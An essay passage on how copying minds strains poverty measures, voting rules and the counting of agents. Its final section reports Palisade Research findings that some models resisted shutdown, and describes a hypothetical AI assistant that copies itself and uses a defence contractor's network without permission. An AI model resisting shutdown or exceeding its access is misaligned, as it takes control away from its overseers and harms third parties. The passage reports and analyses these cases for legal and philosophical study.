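Subramanian gives a compact numerical version, with a poverty line of 2:

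1. In (1, 1), both people are poor. If one person's income rises from 1 to 3, the incomes become (1, 3). By monotonicity, there is less poverty in (1, 3) than in (1, 1).
2. A population with one member, whose income is 1, becomes (1, 1) when that person gains a duplicate. By replication invariance, there is as much poverty in (1, 1) as in (1).
3. The same population of one becomes (1, 3) when someone with an income of 3 arrives. By population focus, there is as much poverty in (1, 3) as in (1).

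By steps 2 and 3, (1, 1) and (1, 3) have equal poverty, which contradicts step 1. No measure can satisfy all three axioms.

Most poverty researchers already accept the economist Amartya Sen's argument that poverty is a characteristic of the poor, so a rise in rich people's incomes should not reduce it. Subramanian argues for population focus by extending this idea to the number of rich people. If making a rich person richer does not reduce poverty, it is hard to see why adding another rich person to the population should.

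In *Another Mere Addition Paradox?*, the philosopher Nicole Hassoun (2010) defends a weaker version. She imagines a hundred rich people joining a population of a hundred poor people. The headcount ratio falls from 100 to 50 percent, but nobody has escaped poverty. Under her "no mere addition" axiom, adding a rich person should never reduce poverty, though it may leave it unchanged or increase it.

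Several standard indexes violate her axiom. One of them expresses each poor person's shortfall as a fraction of the poverty line, squares it and averages the results over the whole population. With a poverty line of 4 and incomes of (1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4), this index is 0.188. If one of the people at the line drops to 3 and two more people with incomes of 4 arrive, the index falls to 0.148, even though one more person is poor and nobody has become less poor.

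Defenders of replication invariance could avoid the contradiction by applying monotonicity only to people who remain poor, since step 1 lifts someone over the poverty line. The *income-gap ratio*, which is the average shortfall of the poor as a fraction of the poverty line, would then satisfy all three axioms. But it can rise when someone escapes poverty. With a poverty line of 2 and incomes of 1 and 1.8, the ratio is 0.3. If the second person's income rises to 3, only the poorer person remains in the average, and the ratio rises to 0.5.

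Subramanian also has a proof that doesn't need anyone to cross the poverty line. It replaces monotonicity with the premise that, if all the poor have the same income and at least one person is not poor, adding another equally poor person makes poverty worse. The incomes from the Gini example show how it works. Replication invariance implies that (1, 3) and (1, 1, 3, 3) have equal poverty. The new premise implies that (1, 3, 3) has less poverty than (1, 1, 3, 3), which contains one more poor person. So (1, 3, 3) has less poverty than (1, 3), which means that duplicating the rich person has reduced poverty, and this violates Hassoun's axiom.

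Replication invariance alone implies nothing about selective copying, but it does when combined with other axioms. Suppose a population has one rich person and one poor person. If duplicating both leaves poverty unchanged, and duplicating the poor person increases it, then duplicating the rich person must reduce it.

### Alternatives to replication invariance

Subramanian discusses several replacements. *Replication scaling* requires measured poverty to grow by a factor of k when everyone is replicated k times, as the aggregate headcount does. *Flexible replication responsiveness* requires it to grow by a factor of kᵝ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, replicating everyone four times doubles measured poverty. The measure √A × (1 + H) has this property, where H is the headcount ratio and A is the aggregate headcount. Another measure, which Subramanian adapts from Eduardo Arriaga's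 1970 work on urbanisation, is H × A.

The table applies these measures to the earlier incomes, with a poverty line of 2.

| Measure | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount ratio, H | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Aggregate headcount, A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| H × A | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| √A × (1 + H) | 1.50 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.12 |

The two mixed measures can break ties. They rank the country with more poor people as worse when poverty rates are equal, and the country with the higher rate as worse when the numbers of poor people are equal. But they do not reconcile the conflicting axioms. Both measures fall when the rich person is duplicated, which violates population focus, and rise when everyone is duplicated, which violates replication invariance. Arriaga's product exactly doubles when everyone is duplicated, so under uniform replication it is no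 compromise between the poverty rate and the number of poor people, which also doubles.

Hassoun instead modifies the standard indexes by adding up the shortfalls of the poor without dividing by population size. The resulting total satisfies monotonicity, population focus and Population Consistency, the last because replicating two populations k times multiplies both their totals by k and so preserves their ranking. The contradiction therefore depends on requiring replication to preserve the amount of poverty, rather than only the ranking of populations.

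### What defenders can answer

The best defence of replication invariance is that "poverty" can mean two things. Subramanian distinguishes "how poor a society is" from "how much poverty there is" in it. Replication invariance suits measures of the first and population focus suits measures of the second, so a measure of only one need not satisfy both axioms. Hassoun accepts a similar distinction, suggesting that Swaziland might be poorer than China because a higher proportion of its people are poor, even if China contains more poverty.

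Subramanian replies that most existing measures mix the two questions. They don't depend on how much rich people earn, which makes sense only if poverty concerns the poor alone, yet they do depend on how many rich people there are. He thinks a consistent measure should depend on both or neither.

This charge of inconsistency is weaker than it looks. Subramanian himself describes a *likelihood principle*, under which poverty should increase with the probability of encountering a poor person. That probability depends on how many people are not poor but not on how rich they are, which is the combination he calls inconsistent. Someone who had to join a society without knowing her place in it would also have good reason to care about the probability. Hassoun answers that adding people who are not poor makes the society better to join without reducing the amount of poverty in it. That is a fair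 answer if the question is how much poverty exists, but it does not show that the headcount ratio is a bad measure of the risk of being poor.

Replication invariance also has a practical defence. Subramanian concedes that inequality measurement without it is "hard to conceive of", because economists would have to give up comparing Lorenz curves. This is a good reason to keep the axiom for inequality, where his objection about the number of poor people does not arise, but not to impose it on poverty or total welfare, where population size may be part of what we want to know.

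For most purposes, Subramanian's simplest suggestion is to publish both the poverty rate and the number of poor people. This would be especially useful if minds could be copied. A country with fifty poor residents and fifty others could cut its poverty rate from 50 to 33 percent by making one well-off copy of each person who is not poor, but it would still have fifty poor residents. Deleting poor copies would lower both figures. Hassoun acknowledges the same problem with her own index, which would fall if someone killed the poor, and replies that lowering measured poverty is not by itself a reason to act.

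## Duplicating a single voter

When one B supporter in the electorate of 100 adds 21 copies of herself, she changes the candidates' shares of the vote. Homogeneity doesn't apply here, because it covers only uniform replication, which leaves the shares unchanged. Homogeneous rules can therefore give different results when she is copied. Under majority rule, the winner changes from A to B. Under the rule that elects whoever gets the fewest votes, the winner changes from B to A. A rule that gives a tie whenever two voters disagree gives a tie both before and after the copying.

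An axiom that covered the duplication of a single voter would have to compare electorates with different proportions of ballots. The obvious candidate is that adding a duplicate ballot never changes the outcome. This fits the idea that a new copy's first ballot only repeats an opinion that officials have already counted, but the axiom rules out majority voting.

### The duplicate-ballot axiom

Write P + b for the profile P with one more ballot of type b. The duplicate-ballot axiom requires that, whenever P already contains a ballot of type b,

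f(P + b) = f(P).

The axiom implies homogeneity, because we can build kP from P by adding duplicates one at a time. The converse is false, since majority rule is homogeneous but duplicating a single voter can change its outcome.

Suppose A wins an election by 99 votes to 1. Of A's ballots, 98 are duplicates of the remaining one, so removing them one at a time never changes the outcome:

f(99, 1) = f(98, 1) = ... = f(1, 1).

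The same steps reduce a result of 1 to 99 to f(1, 1), so a landslide for A and a landslide for B must have the same outcome. If the rule is also neutral, that outcome is a tie. Swapping the candidates' names leaves "one for A, one for B" unchanged, so it must also leave the set of winners unchanged, which is only possible if the set contains both candidates.

Removing the duplicates from any profile leaves one ballot of each type. An anonymous rule that satisfies the axiom can therefore depend only on which ballots occur, not on how many there are of each. With two candidates, there are only three cases: everyone votes for A, everyone votes for B, or the voters disagree. A neutral rule must declare a tie in the third case.

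Giving up neutrality allows rules that are at least decisive. For example, a motion might pass only if nobody opposes it. Many criminal juries must be unanimous to convict, and duplicating a juror would not change whether they are, since a single hold-out can already prevent a conviction. But in a large electorate, this rule would let one person in a million block a change that everyone else wanted.

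The axiom implies anonymity, so giving up anonymity does not help. Suppose Ann has voted and Bob then casts an identical ballot. The outcome does not change. If Ann now withdraws, it still does not change, because her ballot duplicates Bob's. Bob has replaced Ann without affecting the outcome, and repeating this step can replace every voter with someone else who votes the same way. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove a version of this result in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025).

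The axiom goes wrong because it treats everyone who casts the same ballot as a copy of one voter. Ninety-nine strangers who independently support A get no more influence than one. A narrower axiom would require only that the outcome stay the same when a lineage gains a copy that votes the same way as the rest of the lineage. Majority rule can satisfy this version if each lineage has one vote, but officials then need a record of lineages as well as the ballots.

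With three or more candidates, ignoring exact duplicates also leaves a loophole. Suppose officials count each distinct ranking once and elect the candidate with the most first places. If 99 voters submit A, B, C, one submits B, A, C and another submits B, C, A, then B wins by two rankings to one. A single B supporter could get the same result by making one copy that swaps her last two choices. Dr. Evil exploited a similar loophole when he made each of his copies slightly different.

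### Voting under false names

Computer scientists arrived at nearly the same axiom by studying online polls, where one person can vote from several accounts. Conitzer and Yokoo's *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (2010) gives the example of a global vote for the "New Seven Wonders of the World". Internet voters needed only an email address, and some candidates received implausibly many votes.

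A voting rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody gains by voting more than once. It satisfies *participation* if nobody gains by not voting. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that these two conditions imply the duplicate-ballot axiom when there is always a single winner and no voter is indifferent between candidates. Suppose a woman casts a second ballot identical to her first. By false-name-proofness, she can't prefer the new winner to the old one. By participation, she can't prefer the old winner either, because a separate voter with the same preferences could have cast the second ballot without making the result worse for herself. Since the woman isn't indifferent between candidates, the two winners must be the same candidate.

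If multiple voting should never help and honest voting should never hurt, the voting rule must therefore ignore duplicates. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that no such rule can also be neutral and always choose a single winner without using chance.

In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2008) allowed the voting rule to use chance. He assumed that voters submit rankings and that the rule treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. A voter can cast extra votes for free, and these may differ from the first. The rule must satisfy participation and false-name-proofness whatever the other voters do.

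With two candidates, the best rule under these assumptions elects a unanimous choice and otherwise flips a fair coin. It is easy to check that an A supporter gains nothing from extra votes:

- If everyone else supports A, her one honest vote is enough to make A win.
- If the others disagree, officials will flip the coin whatever she does.
- If everyone else supports B, her first vote forces a coin flip and further votes have no effect.

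The rule is useless for most elections. As Conitzer and Yokoo point out, a candidate with 100 votes has only a 50 percent chance of beating a candidate with one.

Conitzer proved that when there are three or more candidates, every rule meeting his conditions has the same form. With some fixed probability, which may be zero, officials choose a winner at random from all the candidates. Otherwise they draw two candidates at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that candidate wins, and if the voters disagree, officials flip a coin between the two.

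Even a unanimous favourite can lose under such a rule. If every voter ranks three candidates in the order A, B, C, then A wins at most two-thirds of the time, because one draw in three leaves A out. With ten candidates, everybody's favourite would be in the draw only one time in five.

Requiring that a unanimous favourite always wins can give a voter a reason to stay at home. Suppose officials elect the unanimous favourite if there is one and otherwise choose among three candidates at random. If everyone else supports A, a voter who slightly prefers B to A but dreads C does better to stay at home, because voting honestly would replace a certain victory for A with a one-in-three chance of C.

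Choosing a random voter and electing her favourite fails for a different reason. In an electorate of 100, each voter has a 1 percent chance of deciding the result. If one of them adds 99 copies of herself, the chance that she or one of her copies decides it rises to just over 50 percent.

Decisions about several separate items allow slightly better rules. A library could buy every book that at least one member requests, or only the books that all of them request. Under either rule, a second identical request has no effect. Bonifacio and Fioravanti credit Fioravanti and Massó with showing that these rules work when members judge each item separately, but they fail when the items interact. Suppose a hiring committee appoints anyone nominated by at least one member. One member wants to hire Borda, but would rather have Condorcet alone than both, because the two would quarrel. If a colleague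 has nominated Condorcet, the first member does better by not voting.

The false-name theorems show how much a voting rule must give up to remove the incentive for copying when copies cannot be distinguished from unrelated voters. They do not show that copies should have no votes, because they concern extra ballots with no separate voter behind them. A fake account has no interests of its own, whereas a copy is a mind that has to live with the result, so it may be right for its vote to affect the result.

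### Costly identities and partial checks

Conitzer's theorem assumes that extra votes are free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) suppose instead that the first vote is free and each additional one costs c. A voter gains 1 if her favourite wins and 0 otherwise, so if making a copy costs her £10,000 and winning is worth £1 million to her, c is 0.01.

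The best rule for two candidates still elects a unanimous choice. If both candidates have at least one vote and A is level or ahead, A's chance of winning is

1/2 + c × (A's votes − B's votes),

up to a maximum of 1. Neutrality fixes the chance at one-half when the vote is tied. After that, each additional vote can raise it by at most c, or somebody would find an extra vote worth buying. With c at 0.01, a lead of 20 gives A a 70 percent chance and a lead of 50 makes victory certain. Once c reaches 0.5, the rule is the same as majority rule.

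The outcome is also almost always the same as under majority rule when the electorate is large. Suppose each voter independently prefers A with some fixed probability. As the number of voters grows, a lead small enough to require a lottery becomes less likely, and the chance of electing the majority's favourite approaches 100 percent.

This result depends on each voter paying for her own extra votes. If ten A supporters share the cost of one more vote, each pays only a tenth of c but gets the full benefit of the increase in A's chance of winning. Wagman and Conitzer therefore derive a second rule that also prevents groups from gaining by sharing the cost. Under this rule, A's chance can rise by at most c/k when its total goes from k votes to k + 1, because the k existing supporters could split the cost of the extra vote.

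The table gives A's chance of winning under each rule, with c at 0.01 for the two rules that assume a cost.

| Votes | Extra votes free | Individuals pay | Groups share costs | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 50% | 70% | 50.4% | 100% |
| 120 to 80 | 50% | 90% | 50.4% | 100% |
| 600 to 400 | 50% | 100% | 50.4% | 100% |

The rule for individuals depends on the size of A's lead, not on A's share of the vote, so it is not homogeneous. The rule for groups depends almost entirely on the ratio of the votes, so a larger electorate barely reduces the chance of electing the minority's candidate. Even if c is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring A, the group rule elects the minority's candidate at least 40 percent of the time in very large electorates.

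The group rule seems more relevant to copies, because a lineage whose members want the same result can share the cost of the next copy, and each benefits if their candidate wins. The cost may also be tiny compared with the stakes. For Dr. Evil, c would be close to zero, so even the rule for individuals would be close to a coin flip.

Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule for three candidates, assuming that each voter cares only whether her favourite wins and that every candidate gets at least one vote. When c is 0.2, a candidate with three votes wins 73 percent of the time against two rivals with one vote each. They could not find a general rule for four or more candidates, but they give upper limits on how often the leading candidate can win.

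Conitzer and Yokoo describe how officials who can check identities can restore majority rule without checking everyone. If A leads, officials ask for identification from a group of A's voters one larger than B's total. They remove anyone who doesn't respond and start again with the remaining ballots. In a 90-to-10 vote, they would check only 11 people.

This is enough because, if A leads by m votes, officials leave only m − 1 of A's voters unchecked. A cheat could have changed the result only by controlling at least m + 1 of A's votes, so officials must have checked at least two of the votes she controlled, but she can identify herself only once.

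In the earlier example, B leads by 61 to 60 after one supporter adds 21 copies, so officials check all 61 of B's voters. If the members of a lineage share a single identity, only one of the 22 can respond for it. Officials remove the other 21, and A leads by 60 to 40. They then check 41 of A's voters and declare A the winner.

But an ordinary identity check might not catch copies, since each one can show that it exists and is distinct from the others. Officials would have to check each one's ancestry. Conitzer and Yokoo also mention a memory test that confuses anyone who takes it twice, but this would probably fail too, because a copy made before its original took the test would not remember it.

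### When copying backfires

Extra copies can also harm the person who makes them. In one example, 15 voters use instant runoff (also called the Alternative Vote). Four rank the candidates A, B, C; five rank them B, C, A; and six put C first. A has the fewest first-choice votes and is eliminated. A's four ballots transfer to B, who beats C by 9 to 6.

Now suppose one of the A supporters makes two copies of herself, and both vote as she does. A has six first places, B five and C six, so B is eliminated instead of A. B's ballots transfer to C, who beats A by 11 to 6. By copying herself, the A supporter has changed the winner from B, her second choice, to C, her last.

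| Copies added | First places for A, B, C | First candidate out | Final count | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 5, 6 | A | B 9, C 6 | B |
| 2 | 6, 5, 6 | B | C 11, A 6 | C |
| 6 | 10, 5, 6 | B | C 11, A 10 | C |
| 8 | 12, 5, 6 | B | A 12, C 11 | A |

With one copy, A and B tie for last place. Two to six copies make the result worse for her, seven produce a tie between A and C in the final count, and eight or more elect her favourite. The risk of backfiring is therefore a poor safeguard against copying, because it harms people who make a few copies or misjudge how others will vote, but not those who can make many.

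In reverse, the example shows the *no-show paradox*, in which voters get a better result by staying at home. If two of the six A supporters in the enlarged electorate abstain, B wins instead of C. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams described the paradox in 1983, using the same voting rule. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) notes that the usual definition concerns a group of voters who cast the same ballot. A lineage that has not yet diverged is such a group.

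The *twin paradox* is the special case of the no-show paradox in which a voter gets a worse result because someone with identical preferences also votes. This version suits copies because the original is normally already voting when a copy joins. *Topological aggregation, the twin paradox and the no show paradox* (2016) uses similar proofs for both paradoxes in a setting where votes and results are points in a space.

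Earlier research suggested that the no-show paradox is rare. Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, finds that instant runoff is much more vulnerable when voters and candidates lie along a single line, such as a left–right political scale. In one test of 100,000 simulated elections, Mohsin placed five candidates at random among evenly spread voters. In about 5.2 percent of these elections, the middle candidate beat the neighbour on the right in the final round. In about 19 percent of those cases, a group of voters at the far left would have got a winner they preferred if they had abstained.

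This is only about 1 percent of simulated elections, but that figure covers just one of several ways the paradox can occur. The paradox becomes more common with more candidates. The abstaining voters in this test all have the same ranking, so they could equally be copies of one person. Voters at the extremes are particularly likely to be affected.

A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner avoids the paradox when preferences lie along a line. If the six C supporters in the example put B second, the voters' preferences fit on a line with B in the middle, and a Condorcet rule would elect B both times. B beats A by 11 to 4 and C by 9 to 6 before the copying, and beats each by 11 to 6 after it.

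Mohsin gives a short proof for all such electorates, which we can restate for copies. Suppose copying a voter who prefers B to C changes the winner from B to C. Since C wins the enlarged election, at least as many of its voters prefer C to B as prefer B to C. The copies all prefer B, so before they were added, more voters preferred C to B than B to C, and B could not have won.

### Moulin's theorem

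Condorcet rules lose this protection when preferences do not fit on a line. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four candidates and 25 voters, no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can satisfy participation. Later work lowered the number of voters to 21, and Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) lowered it to 12 in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*. They also constructed a Condorcet rule for four candidates that satisfies participation with up to 11 voters, so 12 is the minimum.

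Brandt and colleagues found their proofs by computer search. Twelve voters can rank four candidates in 24¹², or about 37 million billion, ways, far too many to check one by one. So they first limited the search to rules that depend only on the margins in head-to-head contests. They then used patterns in the computer's proofs to find a general argument that people can check by hand.

A simpler result of theirs, about *minimax*, shows how these arguments work. Minimax is the Condorcet rule that elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. They give an election with six voters and four candidates in which, whoever wins, a new voter could get a worse result by voting than by abstaining. If A or B wins, adding a voter who ranks the candidates A, B, C, D makes C win. If C or D wins, adding a voter who ranks them D, C, B, A makes B win.

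In Moulin's theorem, the voter who joins might not have a twin in the electorate, but we can extend the theorem to copies. Suppose we add 24 voters, one for each possible ranking of four candidates, to every electorate in the 12-voter proof. Each ranking cancels its reverse, so the head-to-head margins and the Condorcet winners stay the same. The proof works as before, but now everyone who joins has a twin who is already voting. Every Condorcet rule for four candidates must therefore produce the twin paradox in some electorate of at most 36 voters.

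Participation covers two kinds of harm that copies might do. *Positive involvement* requires that adding a voter who ranks a winning candidate first never makes that candidate lose. *Negative involvement* requires that adding a voter who ranks a losing candidate last never makes that candidate win. Instant runoff violates negative involvement, as in the earlier example of the A supporter's two copies. It satisfies positive involvement because an extra ballot with the winner on top stays with the winner throughout the count and so cannot change the order in which the other candidates are eliminated.

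Some Condorcet rules violate positive involvement. Black's rule, for example, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count. Suppose 13 voters submit these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 5 | C, A, B |
| 1 | A, C, B |

A beats B by 10 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 6, and C beats A by 8 to 5. There is no Condorcet winner, so A wins on Borda points, with 15 to C's 14 and B's 10. Now the voter in the last row adds two copies. C beats both A and B by 8 to 7, which makes C the Condorcet winner. The voter has cost her favourite the election by adding two more ballots that put A first. (A third copy would restore A, by tying A with C and returning the decision to the Borda count.)

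Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit argue in *Split Cycle* (2020) that such a failure is a defect even if everyone votes sincerely and nobody considers staying home. A candidate should not lose because more people rank that candidate first. This is persuasive when the extra voters are newcomers, but less so when they are copies. Someone who thinks that copies add no new support may see no reason for them to help A, though even on that view they should not hurt A.

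Minimax always elects the Condorcet winner and satisfies positive involvement, so it would prevent this kind of harm. However, it can elect a candidate who loses to every rival head-to-head. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement and resolvability*, proves that any rule that has both properties and never elects such a candidate must sometimes produce a tie in which at least one tied candidate could not become the sole winner through the addition of a single voter.

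Allowing more voters to break the tie does not help, for any fixed number n. To prove this, Holliday replaces each voter in the original electorates with n copies. This multiplies every head-to-head margin by n, so n tie-breaking voters have no more effect than one had before.

Scoring rules avoid the no-show paradox. Under the Borda count, for example, each ballot gives more points to the candidates its voter prefers, so an extra copy of her can never shift the result towards someone she likes less. This also makes copying a safer way to win. If a scoring rule gives every copy a full vote, a voter can add copies without knowing how anyone else will vote, and she risks only their cost.

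### Copied candidates

Voting theorists also study copied candidates, which raise a separate problem. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman introduced *independence of clones*, where clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) summarises the condition as requiring that adding a clone leave the winner unchanged, although Tideman's version allows one clone to replace another as the winner. Plurality voting fails this condition. If A leads B by 60 to 40 and a near-identical candidate takes 25 of A's votes, B wins by 40 to 35. Instant runoff meets the condition because the weaker clone's votes transfer to the other. But two copies of one voter were enough to change the instant-runoff winner from B to C, so a rule that handles cloned candidates well may still be vulnerable to copied voters.

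## What counts as a copy, a lineage and a separate voter

A weight function W(n) converts the size of a lineage, n, into votes, so we first have to determine n. This was easy for the B supporter with 21 copies, because all 22 were clearly separate and voted the same way. A less clear case shows how much depends on the unit we count.

Clara, whose mind runs as software, makes three copies of herself: Dora, Edith and Flora. Dora and Edith live in sealed simulations that began in the same state and supply the same inputs, so their thoughts stay identical. Flora makes new friends and changes her values, while Clara carries on as before and keeps hers. In an election, Clara, Dora and Edith support A, and Flora supports B.

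Officials could count at least four things. A *running instance* is one execution of a mind on a computer. A *stream of experience* is what it is like to be someone from one moment to the next. A *bundle of beliefs and desires* is a set of mental states that work together to produce action, as the states of a single agent do. A *line of descent* is a lineage.

| Unit | Number | A to B, with one vote per unit |
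|---|---|---|
| Running instances | 4 | 3 to 1 |
| Streams of experience, if identical minds have one each | 4 | 3 to 1 |
| Streams of experience, if identical minds share one | 3 | 2 to 1 |
| Bundles of beliefs and desires | 2 | 1 to 1 |
| Lines of descent | 1 | One vote between all four |

The fourth row assumes that Clara, Dora and Edith have the same goals and don't care which one of them achieves those goals. If each mainly wants things for herself, there are four bundles. So A's lead of two votes can fall to zero without anyone changing her mind.

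### Two brains in the same state

The second and third rows differ on Dora and Edith. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls the two positions *Duplication* and *Unification*. Duplication is the thesis that two brains in the same conscious state have two streams of experience that feel exactly alike. Unification is the thesis that they have only one stream, and that the second brain is a redundant physical basis for it. Bostrom assumes that either brain would be conscious if the other did not exist, and gives four arguments for Duplication.

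The first argument against Unification is ethical. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so the pain is no reason not to make it. Torturing someone would also add no pain if the resulting brain state already existed somewhere else. But it is very hard to believe that a distant duplicate could make torture harmless, so we should reject Unification.

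The second argument adds two premises from physics, that the universe is probably infinite and that random processes have some chance of producing any possible human brain state. If so, every such state almost certainly exists somewhere, whatever we do. Under Unification, nobody could then cause a pain or pleasure that would not have existed anyway, so trying to prevent suffering would be pointless. Bostrom finds it much more plausible that our actions affect which experiences exist.

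The third argument is about evidence. In an infinite universe, observers somewhere get every possible result from every measurement. The background radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, but a few deceived observers will see a reading of 3.1. Our reading of 2.7 is good evidence because, if the temperature really is 2.7, far more observers see that figure than see 3.1. Under Unification, each precisely specified experience occurs only once, however many brains have it. Readings of 3.1 would then be as common as readings of 2.7, so our reading would not be evidence of the true temperature.

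Bostrom's last argument appeals to intuition. Under Unification, your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that no other brain has ever been in. It might stop at 10:34, when it enters a state that some brain in a remote galaxy was in millions of years ago.

Bostrom's appeal to an infinite universe also needs the premise that a local addition matters. If infinitely many brains are already in pain, one more leaves the total infinite, so Duplication alone does not let us change the total. The first and last arguments don't depend on cosmology and are more persuasive. The first argues, unusually, from what would be wrong to what exists. Bostrom defends this by suggesting that the question gets part of its meaning from its consequences for ethics and evidence.

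The only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom could find was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching parts one at a time until each brain has moved to the other end. You never seem to cross the table, yet you finish on the far side, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we decide to call yours.

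Bostrom also asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines slicing a computer lengthwise by sliding insulation through every wire and component, then pulling the halves apart. He argues that the second stream of experience begins with the insulation, because from then on each half would respond separately if it received different inputs. By this test, Dora and Edith are two, since a change to Edith's simulation would affect only her. Bostrom argues that there can be a fractional number of experiences if the insulation is incomplete or leaky.

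In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Pruss (2004) doubts that Dora and Edith can count as exactly two minds under functionalism, a standard theory on which anything with the right pattern of inputs, internal states and outputs is a mind. If we pair each component of Dora with the matching component of Edith and treat each pair as a single component, the pairs go through the same pattern as Dora does, so they form a third mind. If being part of a larger mind disqualifies Dora, it also disqualifies Edith, and only the larger mind is left. Pruss treats this as a reason to give up functionalism. Election officials need not give it up, because the supposed third mind has no ballot beyond the two that Dora and Edith already cast.

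### Whether a second identical life adds anything

A person can accept Duplication and still think that the second stream adds little of value. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) imagines that Alice and several other 21-year-olds are dying, and that doctors have just enough time to scan their brains. Programmers can then run Alice's future life N times or run N different people's lives once each. Every life is equally good, and each runs in a simulation that affects no one outside it. Running Alice repeatedly takes only one scan, so it is probably cheaper. If the value of lives simply adds up, that makes it the better choice.

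Kent describes two intuitions that oppose this. *Replication inferiority* is the view that N runs of Alice's life are worth less than N different lives. *Replication futility* is the stronger view that they are worth no more than one run. Neither requires Unification, because someone could believe that every run is a distinct life, with its own experiences, and still think that repeating it adds no value.

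Kent does not claim to settle the matter, but he finds it hard to avoid thinking that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. Diminishing returns don't explain this intuition. We value an eleventh orange less than the first because we tire of oranges, but nobody is watching the Alices and no Alice remembers the other runs, so nobody tires of the repetition. Fairness is a better explanation, since it seems unjust to give Alice N lives while the others get none, but it doesn't apply if nobody else was available to scan.

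Dai (2009), in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, reaches a similar intuition through a gamble. A powerful being called Omega tells you that you and everyone you know live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running. The organisation that maintains them is almost out of money and was going to pick between two options at random, but Omega has arranged for you to choose instead:

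- Under option A, the organisation shuts down 99 copies and keeps the last one running until the universe ends.
- Under option B, it makes a bet with a 1 percent chance of saving all 100 copies and a 99 percent chance of losing them all.

The expected number of surviving copies is one in both cases, so a utilitarian who gives each copy full value should be indifferent. Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would too. The underlying intuition, which he calls "identical copy immortality", is that losing copies matters little as long as one survives.

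He also points out that if other quantum branches or possible worlds contain copies of us, the same intuition implies that we should hardly mind dying, which few people can accept. One commenter tested the intuition by supposing that someone else had guaranteed the survival of another 50 copies. Option A then no longer has the advantage of preventing total extinction, so indifference between A and B looks more reasonable. But the commenter still preferred either option to switching off all 100 copies and spending the money on a good time, which would be just as good if extra copies added nothing.

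Dai asked in the comments whether the preference for A comes from partial belief in Unification or from a separate judgement that two identical streams are not worth twice as much as one. His gamble can't show which. It also concerns lives that people want to continue, as Kent's example does, whereas Bostrom's strongest case concerns pain. A second identical happy life may seem to add little, while a second identical torture seems to add a great deal, and a single principle that supports both reactions is hard to find.

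### From experiences to votes

Even if Bostrom is right that Dora and Edith have separate experiences, it doesn't follow that they should have separate votes. He says the number of persons is a different question, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people might share one. An argument for two votes therefore also needs the premises that each stream of experience belongs to a different person and that each person should have a full vote. A commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, writing as Dre, objected that giving each person one vote needs its own justification, even if we can count the people.

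That justification depends on what votes are for. Duplication helps Edith's case if votes are meant to protect interests, because a bad government could hurt her as well as Dora, but not if they are meant to contribute judgement, because Edith's ballot is certain to match Dora's.

Replication futility implies that Edith's life adds no value to Dora's, but it doesn't follow that the two should share one vote. Kent's example is about whether to create lives that affect nobody else. Someone could think it pointless to create Edith and still believe that, now she exists, other people must take her interests into account. Dai's intuition bears more directly on a vote about survival. If officials planned to shut down one of the two, he would presumably think that Dora and Edith had little to lose, and so little need of a second vote to prevent it. That reasoning would not apply to a vote about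 how to treat them while both are running.

Unification could make the number of votes depend on the serial numbers on ballot papers, which few people would want. If Dora and Edith share one stream of experience, officials could create a second just by giving them ballot papers with different serial numbers. The two would see different digits, so their experiences would no longer match.

### Counting agents by their goals

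Courts may need to count AI systems before election officials do. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with an imaginary AI assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and one of the systems uses a defence contractor's network without permission. Courts would need to identify which human, if any, is responsible, a problem that Arbel and colleagues call *thin* identity. Deterring the AI systems themselves also requires *thick* identity, which means dividing them into lasting units with coherent goals.

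Arbel and colleagues illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if the twins are equally happy whenever either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, and the law can deter them only by treating them as one agent and punishing both. They therefore propose to count agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. They say this method does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or have moral status.

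The principle is hard to apply because nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its internal workings, and two copies might behave alike but have different goals. In experiments by Palisade Research, some models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after being told that no other copy of them existed. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models care about their copies as they do about themselves, though the effect of a single sentence in a prompt is weak evidence about a model's goals.

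Their solution is a legal entity with human owners and AI managers, which could own property and be sued. The managers would risk losing the entity's money if they shared control with systems that had different goals, so they would have a reason to keep such systems out. Over time, each entity should come to act as one agent. This would not work for voting, because if each entity had a vote, a group of AI systems with the same goals could gain power by setting up more entities.

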